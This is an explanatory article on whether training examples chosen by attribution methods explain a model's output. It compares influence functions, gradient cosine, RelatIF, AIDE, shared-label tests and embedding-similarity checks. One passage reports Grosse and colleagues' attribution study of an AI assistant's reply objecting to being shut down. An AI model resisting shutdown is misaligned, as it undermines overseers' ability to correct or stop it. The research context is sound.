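# Shared Labels and Embedding Similarity as Tests of Whether Training Examples Explain a Model's Output

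## Training examples as explanations, and what it means for one to be relevant

An example-based explanation accounts for a machine learning model's output by presenting a few items from its training data. The label "cat" on a photograph might come with three training photographs of cats, and a chatbot's answer with three documents from its training text. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, liken this to the way people decide by recalling earlier cases, which makes such explanations easy to follow for users who know little about machine learning.

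The examples come from training data attribution methods, which score training examples by their contribution to one particular output. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how a prediction would change if the model had never had a given training example. The size of that change is the example's influence. Measuring it exactly means retraining the model once for every example, which takes too much compute for a large model, so practical methods estimate it. These estimates remain contested, and Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still call finding the most influential training data a fundamental open problem. Without known correct answers to compare against, researchers often use a simpler test and check whether the examples in an explanation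 are relevant to the output.

### From ranking to check

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, fine-tuned three small language models on a public dataset of instructions and responses. They then took 1,000 test instances to explain, each consisting of an input and the model's output for it. For each instance, a ranking method scored about 86,600 training examples.

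A user cannot read all 86,600 scored documents, so a selection rule kept 1, 5, 10 or 25 of them. Schoenegger and Roth call the obvious rule of keeping the top-ranked examples naive, because these often repeat one another or are outliers that rank high for many unrelated test instances. The examples kept by whichever rule is used form the selection, which is all that a user sees.

The last part is the relevance check, a procedure for judging whether the selected examples bear on the test instance. Some researchers measure how close the examples are to the test instance in an embedding space. Hanawa and colleagues' identical class test compares the top example's label with the model's prediction. Other researchers train a model on only the selected examples and check whether it reproduces the original outputs. Schoenegger and Roth add a score for how well the gradients of the selected examples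 can reconstruct the test instance's gradient.

The same quantity can serve as a ranking method or a relevance check. Embedding similarity is a common relevance check, but Schoenegger and Roth (2026) use it as a ranking method in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They compare twelve ranking methods that draw on four sources of information: gradients, the model's hidden states, separate embedding models, and word overlap.

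Using embedding similarity both to select training examples and to check their relevance is circular. Suppose a developer picks the five training examples with the highest embedding similarity to the test instance, then reports that their average similarity is high. No other five could have scored higher, so the report would look just as good if embedding similarity had nothing to do with why the model answered as it did. Using a second embedding model for the check is of limited help, because the two embedding models in Schoenegger and Roth's comparison agreed closely.

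### What the methods compute

Most ranking methods for language models start from the loss, which is large when the model gives the target output a low probability. It is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. If a model gives the answer "Canberra" a probability of 0.8, the loss on that answer is about 0.22; at a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3. For longer text, the loss is the sum of the losses on the individual tokens (words or pieces of words). When the aim is to explain an output, the target is the output the model produced, even if it is wrong.

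The loss gradient for an example is a vector with one entry for each model parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss on that example changes as the parameter changes. For a model with a billion parameters, every gradient has a billion entries, so methods usually compress gradients or compute them for only some layers.

An embedding is also a vector, but it represents a text rather than a change to the model. It can come from the model's own hidden states, such as the final layer's state at the last token, or from a separate encoder trained to place similar texts close together. The difference between embeddings and loss gradients matters most in a classifier, where the last hidden layer encodes only the input. Two copies of one photograph, labeled "cat" and "dog", therefore have identical embeddings but very different loss gradients.

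BM25 is a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query, with more weight on rare words. It needs no neural network, and a training text gets the same score whichever model produced the output.

Three formulas turn gradients into scores. Write *t* for the loss gradient of the test instance and *g* for that of a training example.

- Gradient dot product: *t* · *g*
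- Gradient cosine: (*t* · *g*) / (‖*t*‖ ‖*g*‖)
- Influence function: −*t* · *H*⁻¹*g*

A small training step on the example moves the parameters slightly along −*g*, which lowers the test loss in proportion to the dot product *t* · *g*. A positive score therefore means that another step on this example would make the model's output more probable. An example with a very long gradient can score high even if that gradient is only slightly aligned with *t*. The gradient cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, so it depends only on the angle between them.

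The influence function describes a different intervention. Koh and Liang imagine giving one example slightly more weight in training and letting the parameters reach their new optimum. Per unit of extra weight, the parameters move by −*H*⁻¹*g*, and multiplying by *t* gives the change in test loss. Removing one of *n* examples changes its weight by −1/*n*, so the predicted effect of removal is *t* · *H*⁻¹*g* / *n*. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, point out that *t* can be the gradient of any measurable quantity, not just a loss.

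*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves as the parameters change. Koh and Liang describe its inverse as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples. A single example moves the parameters far in directions where the loss is flat, but only a little where it curves sharply, because there the rest of the data hold them in place.

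The three formulas can disagree even for a model with two parameters. Let the test gradient be (1, 1), and let training examples A and B have gradients (0.5, 0.5) and (6, −4). The dot products are 1 for A and 2 for B, so B ranks first. The cosines are 1 and about 0.2, so A ranks first. Suppose the training loss has a curvature of 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. The influence function then gives −0.625 for A and +2.5 for B, where a negative value means that the example supports the output. B's positive dot product came entirely from the first parameter, which the other data constrain tightly. The inverse Hessian reduces that parameter's contribution, so B counts against the output overall.

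The signs need care. In Koh and Liang's formula a negative score is good news for the output, because extra weight on the example lowers the test loss. The standard labels follow from that:

| Label | Influence score | Predicted effect of removing the example |
|---|---|---|
| Most helpful | Most negative | Test loss rises |
| Most harmful | Most positive | Test loss falls |
| Most influential | Largest absolute value | Largest change, in either direction |

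Other papers use the opposite sign. Hanawa and colleagues drop the minus, so a large positive score marks an example whose removal would raise the test loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) uses a similar convention, in which a positive score predicts that removing the example would lower the model's confidence. Anyone who sorts one paper's scores by the opposite convention will present the strongest evidence against an output as the reason for it. The term "most influential" carries a milder version of this risk because it can refer to examples that support the output or examples that oppose it. In the two-parameter case, the most influential example is the harmful B.

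"Helpful" also refers only to the output in the formula, whether or not that output is correct. If a chatbot wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital, and the loss measures the probability of "Sydney", the most helpful training texts are those that pushed the model toward the mistake.

### Four things "relevant" can mean

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra". Its training data include the four texts below. The model gave Canberra only slightly more probability than Sydney, and someone retrained it four times, leaving out a different text each time.

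| Training text | Resembles the question | Shares the answer | States the fact | Removal changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of Austria? Vienna." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Where do the Raiders play rugby league? Canberra." | No | Yes | No | No |
| "Parliament moved to Canberra, Australia's capital, in 1927." | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Turkey's government sits in Ankara, not Istanbul, and Brazil's in Brasília, not São Paulo." | No | No | No | Yes |

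Removing the Parliament sentence has no effect because the training data contain several near-copies of it. The Ankara sentence mentions neither Australia nor Canberra, but the model learned from it that a capital is often not the largest city, and that was enough to decide the answer when the choice was close. Each text is relevant in some ordinary sense, and a person who wanted to know why the chatbot said "Canberra" could reasonably ask for any of them.

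Resemblance to the input is the oldest of these senses. In *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier (2020) describes the basic pattern, which is that a similar case belonged to this class, so the new one probably does too. This suits a model that predicts from nearest neighbours. For any other model, the neighbours are a proxy for how it works, and the explanation is only as good as the measure of similarity. Hüllermeier's example is a scientific journal whose B rating is justified by pointing to another B-rated journal with similar scores. The first journal's editor could fairly reply that the two differ enough for theirs to deserve an A.

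When outputs are class labels, it is easy to check whether a training example shares the model's output, but sharing it does not guarantee that the example supports that output. Koh and Liang show that training on one image of a handwritten 7 made their classifier less confident that a test image of a 7 was a 7, because the model treated the two images as very different.

With language models, people most often confuse two senses of relevance, stating the answer and causing it, partly because researchers call the search for either one "attribution". *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates them. A corroborative source supports what the output says. It need not be in the training data, and it would support the same sentence if another model had written it. A contributive source is a training example whose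 absence would have changed this model's output.

"Changed" can mean that the loss on the output shifts while the wording stays the same, or that the model gives a different answer. Worledge and colleagues use the example of a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If deleting a source led the model to answer "At least 3,000 kilometers", they would count the source as contributive, since the new answer no longer supports the old one, but they would not count it if the model merely switched to metres. The gradient formulas measure only the loss, so they cannot distinguish these two cases.

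Real models produce cases as odd as the Ankara sentence. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched the whole training corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model with a gradient-based ranking method. For the model's correct statement that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top-ranked text was a credit line for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For its statement that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top-ranked text was the biography of a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu, which plausibly taught the model to link a name with a country. Grosse and colleagues examined a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. In an 810-million-parameter model, the top texts shared little with the reply beyond words such as "continue"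 and "existing". In a 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave the ship's computer behind.

Some odd results are errors. For the statement that Cadillac began in Detroit, Chang and colleagues' method ranked a page about a comics podcast first, which they class as noise. The main difficulty in judging relevance by eye is that a text with no visible connection to the output may be a real cause that nobody would have guessed, or may appear only because the estimate was wrong.

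Which sense of relevance matters depends on how the training examples will be used. A reader checking a medical answer needs sources that state it. Paying authors for their part in an output requires finding the texts that helped cause it. Someone tracing the origin of a false claim needs texts that both state the claim and influenced the model. Worledge and colleagues argue that influence scores alone work badly for this last purpose because they can flag texts whose content is unrelated to the claim.

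### Plausibility, faithfulness and correct estimates

Three other standards are often used alongside relevance. An explanation is plausible if it convinces the people who receive it, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. An influence estimate behind the explanation is correct if it matches the actual effect of removing the training example and retraining the model.

In the Canberra case, the plausible explanation and the faithful one are different. Most users would readily accept the Parliament sentence as an explanation, although deleting it changes nothing. The Ankara sentence made the difference, but most users would take it for a mistake. A check based on resemblance, a shared answer or a stated fact would also pick the Parliament sentence.

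Grosse and colleagues, who scaled influence functions up to large language models, acknowledge that for neural networks the estimates match real retraining poorly. They treat the scores as approximating something narrower, the effect of an example while the model stays close to its current parameters and outputs. Even exact estimates would not guarantee a useful explanation. The top five examples could be five copies of one document, or five texts that strongly influence every output the model gives, and a user would learn almost nothing from them about this output in particular.

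Schoenegger and Roth describe relevance as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. It is not sufficient because BM25 can find a text that matches the output word for word without any information about the model, and the match alone cannot show that the model used that text. Whether relevance is necessary depends on what "relevant" means. If it means having a real effect on the output, then a faithful explanation does have to consist of relevant examples. If it means resemblance, the Ankara sentence is a counterexample because it affected the output but resembles neither the question nor the answer.

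## Checking relevance by shared label

When the model is a classifier, a simple relevance check can be to compare the label it predicts with the label of the training example offered as evidence. If a model labels a photograph as a cat and the example is a dog, most people will think something has gone wrong. Hanawa and colleagues based two tests on that reaction, one for classes and one for the subclasses within them. They took a third test from earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues to detect rankings that don't depend on the model.

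### How to run the three tests

A test instance passes the identical class test if *ȳ*, the label of the training example with the highest score, is the same as *ŷ*, the label the model predicted. The success rate is the share of a few hundred test instances that pass. The test doesn't require retraining the model or judging examples by eye. It uses the predicted label, not the true one, so if the model mistakes a dog for a cat, the top example should be labeled "cat".

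The identical subclass test detects a failure that the class test misses. Suppose a model sorts photographs into animals and vehicles and correctly labels a cat "animal". If the top example is a frog, the labels match, but the user sees the explanation that the cat is an animal because a similar image, of a frog, is also an animal. Let *s*(*z*) be the subclass of an example *z*. The test instance passes if *s*(top example) = *s*(test instance), so here the top example must also be a cat.

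In the subclass test, researchers randomly assign each class in a dataset to one of two new classes, A and B, and train the model using only the new labels. The original classes then serve as subclasses. Hanawa and colleagues assign them at random because a natural grouping, such as animals and vehicles, could favor some ranking methods over others. They use only test instances that the model classified correctly, since a training example from the wrong new class cannot share the test instance's subclass.

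The model randomization test ranks the training set twice for the same test instance, once with the trained model and once with a copy whose parameters are random. It then computes the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. A method that gives nearly the same ranking for both models probably depends little on the model's parameters. Hanawa and colleagues treat a low correlation as a minimal requirement for faithfulness, and the two label tests as minimal requirements for plausibility.

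Hanawa and colleagues justify the label tests by citing algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore an algorithm after seeing it make errors, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey documented in 2015. They argue that a user who sees a dog offered as the reason for "cat" will conclude that the model is wrong, even when the prediction is right, and will eventually ignore its predictions. The argument is weaker for subclasses, because some users would accept the frog, since frogs and cats both have eyes. Hanawa and colleagues reply that a developer cannot count on every user to group things the same way, so only an example from the same subclass is safe for everyone. Their experiments involve no users, so they don't test whether people react this way.

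A model might also not distinguish subclasses at all, in which case even a good ranking method would fail the test. To rule this out, Hanawa and colleagues plotted the models' hidden states in two dimensions. The subclasses formed fairly clear clusters for handwritten digits and questions, but only vague ones for photographs and news headlines. Low subclass scores on photographs and headlines may therefore be due as much to the models as to the ranking methods.

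In the randomization test, some correlation between the trained and random rankings does not prove that the method ignores the model, because it could come from real structure in the data that both models pick up. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that a ranking method called TRAK produced informative scores even from randomly initialized networks.

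### What the experiment found

Hanawa and colleagues ran the tests on two image datasets (MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small photographs), two text datasets (TREC's questions and AGNews's headlines) and two tables of measurements (Vehicle and Segment). They trained logistic regression and neural networks on subsets of the data. For each test, they repeated the procedure 10 times, with 500 randomly drawn test instances each time. The models were small even for their time. The largest had 2.2 million parameters, and the rest had 31,000 or fewer.

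| Ranking method | Identical class | Identical subclass | Model randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 | Passed |
| Cosine of last hidden layer | 0.888 | 0.636 | Passed |
| Cosine of all hidden layers | 0.871 | 0.738 | Failed |
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 | Passed |
| Cosine of raw inputs | 0.669 | 0.621 | Failed |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 | Passed |

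These average success rates need a baseline. Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) point out in *DualView* that random scores would pass the class test at a rate of 1/*C* when there are *C* classes of equal size, which is 0.10 for ten classes. The influence function did no better than random selection on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. It scored 0.09 on MNIST, for a neural network that classified 98% of digits correctly, and 0.10 on CIFAR-10.

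Comparing raw inputs doesn't use the model, so randomizing the model doesn't change the ranking, and the method fails the randomization test by definition. Yet it beat the influence function on both label tests and the gradient dot product on the subclass test.

Gradient cosine scored best, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. Its lead on subclasses is less solid than it looks in the table, because the averages cover different sets of models. Logistic regression has no hidden layers, so the hidden-layer scores come from seven neural networks, while the gradient cosine score comes from all thirteen models. On the same seven networks, gradient cosine averages about 0.72 on subclasses, slightly below the 0.74 for all hidden layers.

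The randomization test counts against using all hidden layers, because the correlation reached 0.78 on MNIST. The cutoff is a matter of judgment, though. Hanawa and colleagues failed methods whose correlation exceeded 0.7 on at least one dataset, and they passed cosine similarity on the last hidden layer, where the correlation reached 0.60 on Segment.

One example from AGNews shows what a user would see with these scores. The model correctly classified a headline about a poll in which John Kerry had widened his lead in California as world news. Gradient cosine returned another world-news headline about a poll, with Bush two points ahead of Kerry. The last hidden layer returned a headline about a hurricane approaching Florida, labeled science and technology, and the influence function returned one about the death of a Greek judo athlete, labeled sports. Gradient cosine gave the most sensible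 result here, but comparing raw inputs, which doesn't use the model, returned the same headline.

Most explanations show more than one example, so Hanawa and colleagues also ran a version of the test that requires all of the top ten examples to match. For the smaller neural network on CIFAR-10, gradient cosine passed the class version 92% of the time, compared with 33% for the last hidden layer. Gradient cosine passed the subclass version 1% of the time. A user who asked why the model chose class A for a cat would therefore almost never see ten cats, though requiring all ten to match is a strict standard.

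### Long gradients and the same few outliers

The gradient dot product and the influence function score badly largely because a few training examples have very long gradients. For a test gradient *t*, even a perfectly aligned example *i* with gradient *g*ᵢ can score no more than ‖*t*‖ ‖*g*ᵢ‖, so another example *j* will outrank it whenever

‖*g*ⱼ‖ cos(*t*, *g*ⱼ) > ‖*g*ᵢ‖.

If *j*'s gradient is 20 times as long, any cosine above 0.05 is enough. The same reasoning applies to the influence function after both gradients are multiplied by *H*^(−1/2), where *H* is the Hessian. On CIFAR-10, Hanawa and colleagues found that few examples had extreme lengths, but that these methods selected almost only those examples. The methods selected the same images for many test instances, regardless of which class the model predicted.

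*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) had already described this problem. Influence functions often return mislabeled or unusual examples, because these have a high loss, and examples with a high loss tend to have a large effect on the parameters. *RelatIF* calls their influence global because they affect predictions in general. A developer looking for bad data may want to see these examples, but a user who gets the same strange example as the explanation for several unrelated predictions has little reason to trust the model.

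Their remedy, relative influence or RelatIF, starts from a different question. Suppose that reweighting a training example may move the parameters only by some small fixed distance. Which example would then change the test loss the most? The answer is the one with the largest value of

|influence| / ‖*H*⁻¹*g*‖,

where the denominator is the size of the parameter shift that the example causes per unit of weight. A second version limits the expected squared change in the model's losses and divides by the square root of the example's influence on itself. Both versions replace a projection with a cosine, so an example can no longer win on length alone.

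Barshan and colleagues identified the most helpful training example for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Influence functions returned only 2,279 distinct examples, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.43. The first version of RelatIF returned 8,264, with an average probability of 0.92. Then, for each of 100 test images, they retrained a digit classifier without the top example. Removing RelatIF's choice raised the test loss by 0.0084 on average, close to the 0.0106 for the influence function's choice, but changed losses across the training set less than a tenth as much.

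Normalizing for length also fixed most, but not all, of the low scores in Hanawa and colleagues' experiment. It raised the influence function's score on the class test from 0.24 to 1.00 for the neural network on AGNews, but only from 0.10 to 0.12 for the smaller network on CIFAR-10. Length cannot fully explain the low CIFAR-10 score, and Hanawa and colleagues do not offer another explanation.

The class test also does not reliably catch outliers. Barshan and colleagues trained a network to predict the language of a surname, and it correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The six most helpful training examples according to influence functions, which included "Bakai" and "Jugai", were all Russian surnames that the model misclassified as Japanese. They do not resemble "Vasyukov" and are the kind of atypical example that RelatIF was designed to avoid, but all six pass the test because they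 are labeled "Russian". RelatIF returned names such as "Gasyukov" and "Tsarakov", which also pass.

### Why gradient cosine almost always passes

For a simple classifier, some algebra shows where gradient cosine's near-perfect score comes from. Take a linear softmax classifier with a weight matrix *W* that has one row per class. It multiplies the input *x* by *W*, and the softmax function turns the results into a vector of probabilities *p*. The error vector is *r* = *p* − *e*, where *e* has a 1 in the position of the example's label and 0 everywhere else. With the usual loss, the derivation takes four steps:

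1. The loss gradient for row *c* of *W* is *r*_c *x*, the input scaled by the error for class *c*.
2. For two examples (*x*, *y*) and (*x*′, *y*′), summing the dot products over all rows gives (*r* · *r*′)(*x* · *x*′).
3. Setting the two examples equal shows that the length of one gradient is ‖*r*‖ ‖*x*‖.
4. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives

gradient cosine = cos(*r*, *r*′) × cos(*x*, *x*′).

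The first factor compares the examples' errors, which depend on their labels, and the second compares their inputs. An error vector is negative in the position of its own label and positive elsewhere. If two examples share a label, their error vectors have the same sign in every position, so the first factor cannot be negative. If the labels differ, the signs differ in two positions, and the factor is often negative. Unless the inputs point in opposite directions, training examples with the predicted label therefore have a large advantage over those with other labels.

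Step 3 also explains the outliers. With two classes, an error vector's length is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct label. A training example whose label gets a probability of 0.1 therefore has an error vector 90 times as long as one whose label gets 0.99. Schoenegger and Roth cite Hammoudeh and Lowd's argument that common methods underestimate the influence of examples the model predicts confidently, because those examples have such small gradients.

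The identity is exact only for a linear classifier or for the last layer of a deeper one, where the last hidden state replaces *x*. To test whether the identity matters for whole networks, Hanawa and colleagues drew two random training images for each CIFAR-10 test image, one from the same class and one from another. They compared the full gradient cosines with the error factor alone and concluded that the error factor was also essential to gradient cosine's success in deep networks.

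The class test therefore favors gradient cosine by construction. The clearest example is the logistic regression model on CIFAR-10, which got only 35% of test images right. Gradient cosine still passed the class test 100% of the time for that model, because its top examples carried the predicted label even when the prediction was wrong. The last hidden layer lacks this advantage because it encodes only the input, so its score of 0.888 is in some ways more informative.

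It is reasonable for gradient cosine to use the labels when ranking examples, because the model learned from them and a method that ignored them would leave out part of how training worked. But this does not make the class test a better test of whether the ranking is good.

Hanawa and colleagues found that the error factor by itself scored around chance on the subclass test. This is because the test always uses two classes, A and B. Each error vector has two entries that add up to zero, so it points in one of two opposite directions. The error factor is +1 for every training example with the predicted label and −1 for every other one. All of class A therefore ties, and only the rest of the gradient can separate the cats from the frogs.

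### What a pass proves

A procedure can get a perfect score on the class test, above gradient cosine's 0.996, without measuring how any training example affected the model. It looks up the model's predicted label, ranks a randomly chosen training example with that label first, and shuffles the rest. If it reshuffles for each model, the rankings for the trained and randomized models are almost uncorrelated, so it also passes the randomization test.

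The procedure does fail the subclass test. If five of CIFAR-10's ten classes fall in each half, it finds the right subclass only about 20% of the time. That is a more useful baseline than the 10% for picking from the whole training set, and some of the other methods compare poorly with it. The gradient dot product scored 0.20 and 0.24 for the two neural networks, so it did little more than find the right half. Gradient cosine scored 0.54 and 0.43. Even so, a subclass match shows only that two images are of the same kind of thing, and comparing raw inputs can often find that without the model.

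Failing the label check is also ambiguous, because an example with a different label can be informative. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) divides influential training examples into four kinds, according to whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether they share its label. For a two-class linear classifier, the gradient dot product from step 2 produces the same four kinds. The labels determine the sign of *r* · *r*′, the inputs determine the sign of *x* · *x*′, and the example supports the prediction if the two signs agree.

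| Kind | Label | Inputs (linear case) | Effect on the prediction | Shared-label check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Same | Point the same way | Supports | Pass |
| Support by contrast | Different | Point opposite ways | Supports | Fail |
| Oppose | Different | Point the same way | Opposes | Fail |
| Oppose by contrast | Same | Point opposite ways | Opposes | Pass |

A shared-label check wrongly rejects training examples that have a different label but helped produce the prediction through contrast. It also wrongly accepts examples that share the label but counted against the prediction, such as a handwritten 7 that lowered the confidence of Koh and Liang's classifier that another image was a 7.

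To choose what to show a user, AIDE keeps the examples in each group with unusually strong influence, then picks a few that are also close to the test instance and different from one another. It shows the two supporting groups for a prediction that looks correct, "support" and "oppose" for an ambiguous one, and all four groups for a wrong one.

In one case, a model classified a photograph of a fish as a dog. People appeared in every example in both the "support" group, labeled "dog", and the "oppose" group, labeled "fish". They did not stand out in the same way among the fish examples that supported the prediction by contrast. Nematov and colleagues inferred that the model was treating people as a sign of a dog, and found other photographs of fish with people that it had misclassified. The supporting dog examples alone would have hinted at this, but the fish examples greatly strengthened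 the evidence.

They also planted a rule in a spam dataset, so that they knew what a good explanation should contain. The data had no French messages, so they added 110 and labeled 88 of them spam and 22 "ham", the usual term for legitimate messages. An explanation for a French test message should include both messages that follow the rule and messages that break it. Among the strongest opposing examples, 91% of those from influence functions and 90% of those from AIDE were rule breakers. All of these rule breakers are labeled "ham", so requiring a shared label would exclude them.

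RelatIF reached only 25%. It discounts the rule breakers as outliers because they have a high loss, even though they are the examples the user needs to see here. For this reason, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, argue against suppressing outliers when the test instance is ambiguous.

It is less clear whether users want contrasting examples. Nematov and colleagues asked 33 volunteers, from master's students to professors, whether each group of examples in AIDE's explanations helped them understand a prediction. Agreement ranged from 80% to 100% for the "support" group and from 60% to 81% across the other three groups, depending on the volunteers' expertise and the type of prediction. The volunteers had just heard how the method worked, saw no competing method, and reported their impressions without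 having to use the explanations for anything. The results suggest that people welcome contrasting examples but still like plain supporting ones best.

Hanawa and colleagues can answer much of this criticism. They offered the tests only as minimal requirements, so a method that fails should be dropped, but one that passes may still be bad. They also limited the tests to explanations of the form "this is a cat because similar images were cats", and left counter-examples to future work. Within those limits, a dog is a bad explanation for why an image was classified as a cat. A random cat would pass, but this is no objection to the tests because nobody claimed that passing was enough.

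The reply works when the tests serve as pass-or-fail filters. It works less well for ranking methods by success rate, which Hanawa and colleagues do when they recommend gradient cosine. If one method scores 0.37 on the class test and another scores 0.99, that is a good reason to distrust the lower-scoring method, but a gap between 0.89 and 0.99 may show only that the higher-scoring method has access to the labels.

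Both label tests are still in use. Yolcu and colleagues apply them as minimal requirements, alongside tests with deliberately corrupted training data. Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) include the class test as a metric in their software toolkit, *quanda*. They classify Hanawa and colleagues' work under heuristics, which check for properties that an explanation should have, and treat comparisons with actual retraining as a separate category. The toolkit's page on PyPI, the Python package index, describes the metric as the proportion of top-ranked examples with the same class or subclass.

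Researchers also use shared labels as an informal check. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), the top supporting examples for a photograph of a samosa are other samosas with the same triangular shape and golden-brown color. The shared label is weak evidence that the method works, since any samosa in the training set has that label. The shape and color are better evidence, but measuring resemblance requires a different kind of check.

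## Checking relevance by embedding similarity

To check relevance by embedding similarity, a developer uses an encoder to turn the test instance and each selected training example into vectors, then measures how closely the vectors align. This check needs no labels, so it works on any data the encoder can handle. But the score depends so much on the setup that two developers could check the same selection and reach opposite conclusions.

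### How to run the check

Nematov and colleagues give a general formula in their paper on class outliers. For a test instance *q* and a selection with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the relevance of the explanation is

(1/*k*) Σᵢ sim(*q*, *x*ᵢ).

The relevance of the ranking method is the average of this value over many test instances. Any measure of semantic similarity that ranges from 0 to 1 can serve as sim. It is usually the cosine between embeddings, which needs rescaling if it can be negative.

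The developer must first choose between a separate encoder and the model's own hidden states, usually those of the final layer. For a text of *T* tokens with final-layer states *h*₁ to *h*_T, the last-token embedding is *h*_T and the mean-pooled embedding is (1/*T*) Σ *h*ᵢ. In most language models, a token's state reflects only the text up to that point, so only *h*_T can reflect the whole text. Mean pooling weights every token equally, so if a 200-token question is followed by a 5-token answer, the answer's tokens get only about 2% of the weight.

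Schoenegger and Roth read the five nearest neighbors of documents from five fine-tuning datasets, comparing those found with a separate encoder to those found with a 7-billion-parameter model's last-token states. The encoder's neighbors tended to share the document's topic, while the last-token neighbors often shared its format and type of response. For one coding problem, the encoder's neighbors had prompts that described similar people, while the last-token neighbors had similarly formatted answers but no evident connection in content. In another case, the test document and two of its last-token neighbors all had dates as answers, though their subjects were unrelated. Schoenegger and Roth checked only two test documents per dataset for each pair of methods, the ones where the neighbors overlapped most and least, so these are tendencies at best.

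There is less evidence on pooling. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), which traces bad outputs to training data through gradients of hidden states, reports that pooling all tokens made its method worse. The useful signal was at the last token of the prompt and the first token of the response, and the last layer usually worked well. These findings may not hold for a plain similarity check.

The developer also has to decide which part of each example to embed.

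| Text embedded | What it favors | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | Examples that ask about the same thing | What the model answered |
| Output only | Examples with a similar response | That the question was different |
| Both together | Examples that are similar overall | A short output after a long prompt |

Nematov and colleagues' formula compares only inputs, so the same selection of training examples would keep the same score even if the model changed its prediction from "dog" to "fish".

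Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the embeddings, whereas a dot product favors examples with long embeddings. Embeddings can also share a large component that inflates every cosine. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Schoenegger and Roth subtract the mean embedding before looking for neighbors, so that the shared component does not determine which ones they find.

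The last choice is whether to score a selection by its average similarity or by its best match. Suppose one selection has similarities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and another has 0.6 five times. The first scores higher on best match (0.9 to 0.6) but lower on average (0.34 to 0.6). Best match suits an interface that shows a single example. If the interface shows more than one, a selection with one good example can score well even when several others are bad.

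In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned chat models on 250 examples, 20 of them harmful. To explain a model's response, they ranked the examples by their similarity to it in the model's own hidden states. For harmful responses from Mistral-7B, the top-ranked example was harmful 96% of the time, but only 16% of the top 20 examples were harmful.

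A similarity score always needs a baseline, because a cosine of 0.5 may be high for one encoder and low for another. Random training examples can serve as the baseline. Using only random examples that have the predicted label makes the comparison stricter.

### Class outliers

Nematov and colleagues use the term "class outliers" for the high-loss training examples that RelatIF was designed to avoid. These examples are typically ambiguous, with some characteristics of another class. Nematov and colleagues tested a model that classifies photographs as dogs or fish, and plotted how often each training image appeared in explanations against its loss. The images that appeared most often usually had a high loss. For three of the four ranking methods, the two most frequent images were hard even for a person to classify.

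A class outlier with the predicted label passes the identical class test, as the surnames returned for "Vasyukov" did. Embedding similarity is more likely to expose it, because an ambiguous image that appears in hundreds of explanations is unlikely to closely resemble every test instance.

Average similarity can't show whether a ranking method keeps returning the same examples, or whether those examples had anything to do with the prediction. Nematov and colleagues therefore add two measures. One is distinguishability, which is how specific each explanation is to its test instance. It can be measured by the active domain, the number of different training examples that appear across all explanations. It can also be measured by the overlap between two randomly chosen explanations, which is the number of examples in both divided by the number in either. For example, two selections of five with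 one example in common have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11.

Measuring correctness requires a planted rule, such as the one that labeled French messages spam. Nematov and colleagues also planted a rule that labeled messages with four digits in a row legitimate and another that labeled short messages with a question mark spam. They confirmed that the model had learned the rules, which it applied correctly to between 83% and 92% of the test messages the rules covered. For a test message covered by a rule, correctness is the share of the selected training examples that meet the rule's condition, whether or not their labels follow the rule.

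Datamodels is a method that trains many models on random subsets of the data and estimates each example's effect from the results. With five examples per explanation, Datamodels and two of the other methods scored as follows.

| Ranking method | Relevance | Active domain | Overlap | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.52 | 0.059 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Datamodels | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
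| RelatIF | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The methods rank in opposite orders on relevance and correctness. Avoiding high-loss examples helps RelatIF find images that resemble the test instance, but also makes it miss the examples that reveal a rule, as it did with the French messages.

Embedding similarity could also easily miss a relevant training example. A model may treat two messages alike only because both contain four digits in a row, such as a delivery code in one and the year 1998 in the other. An encoder that responds to topic would place these messages far apart.

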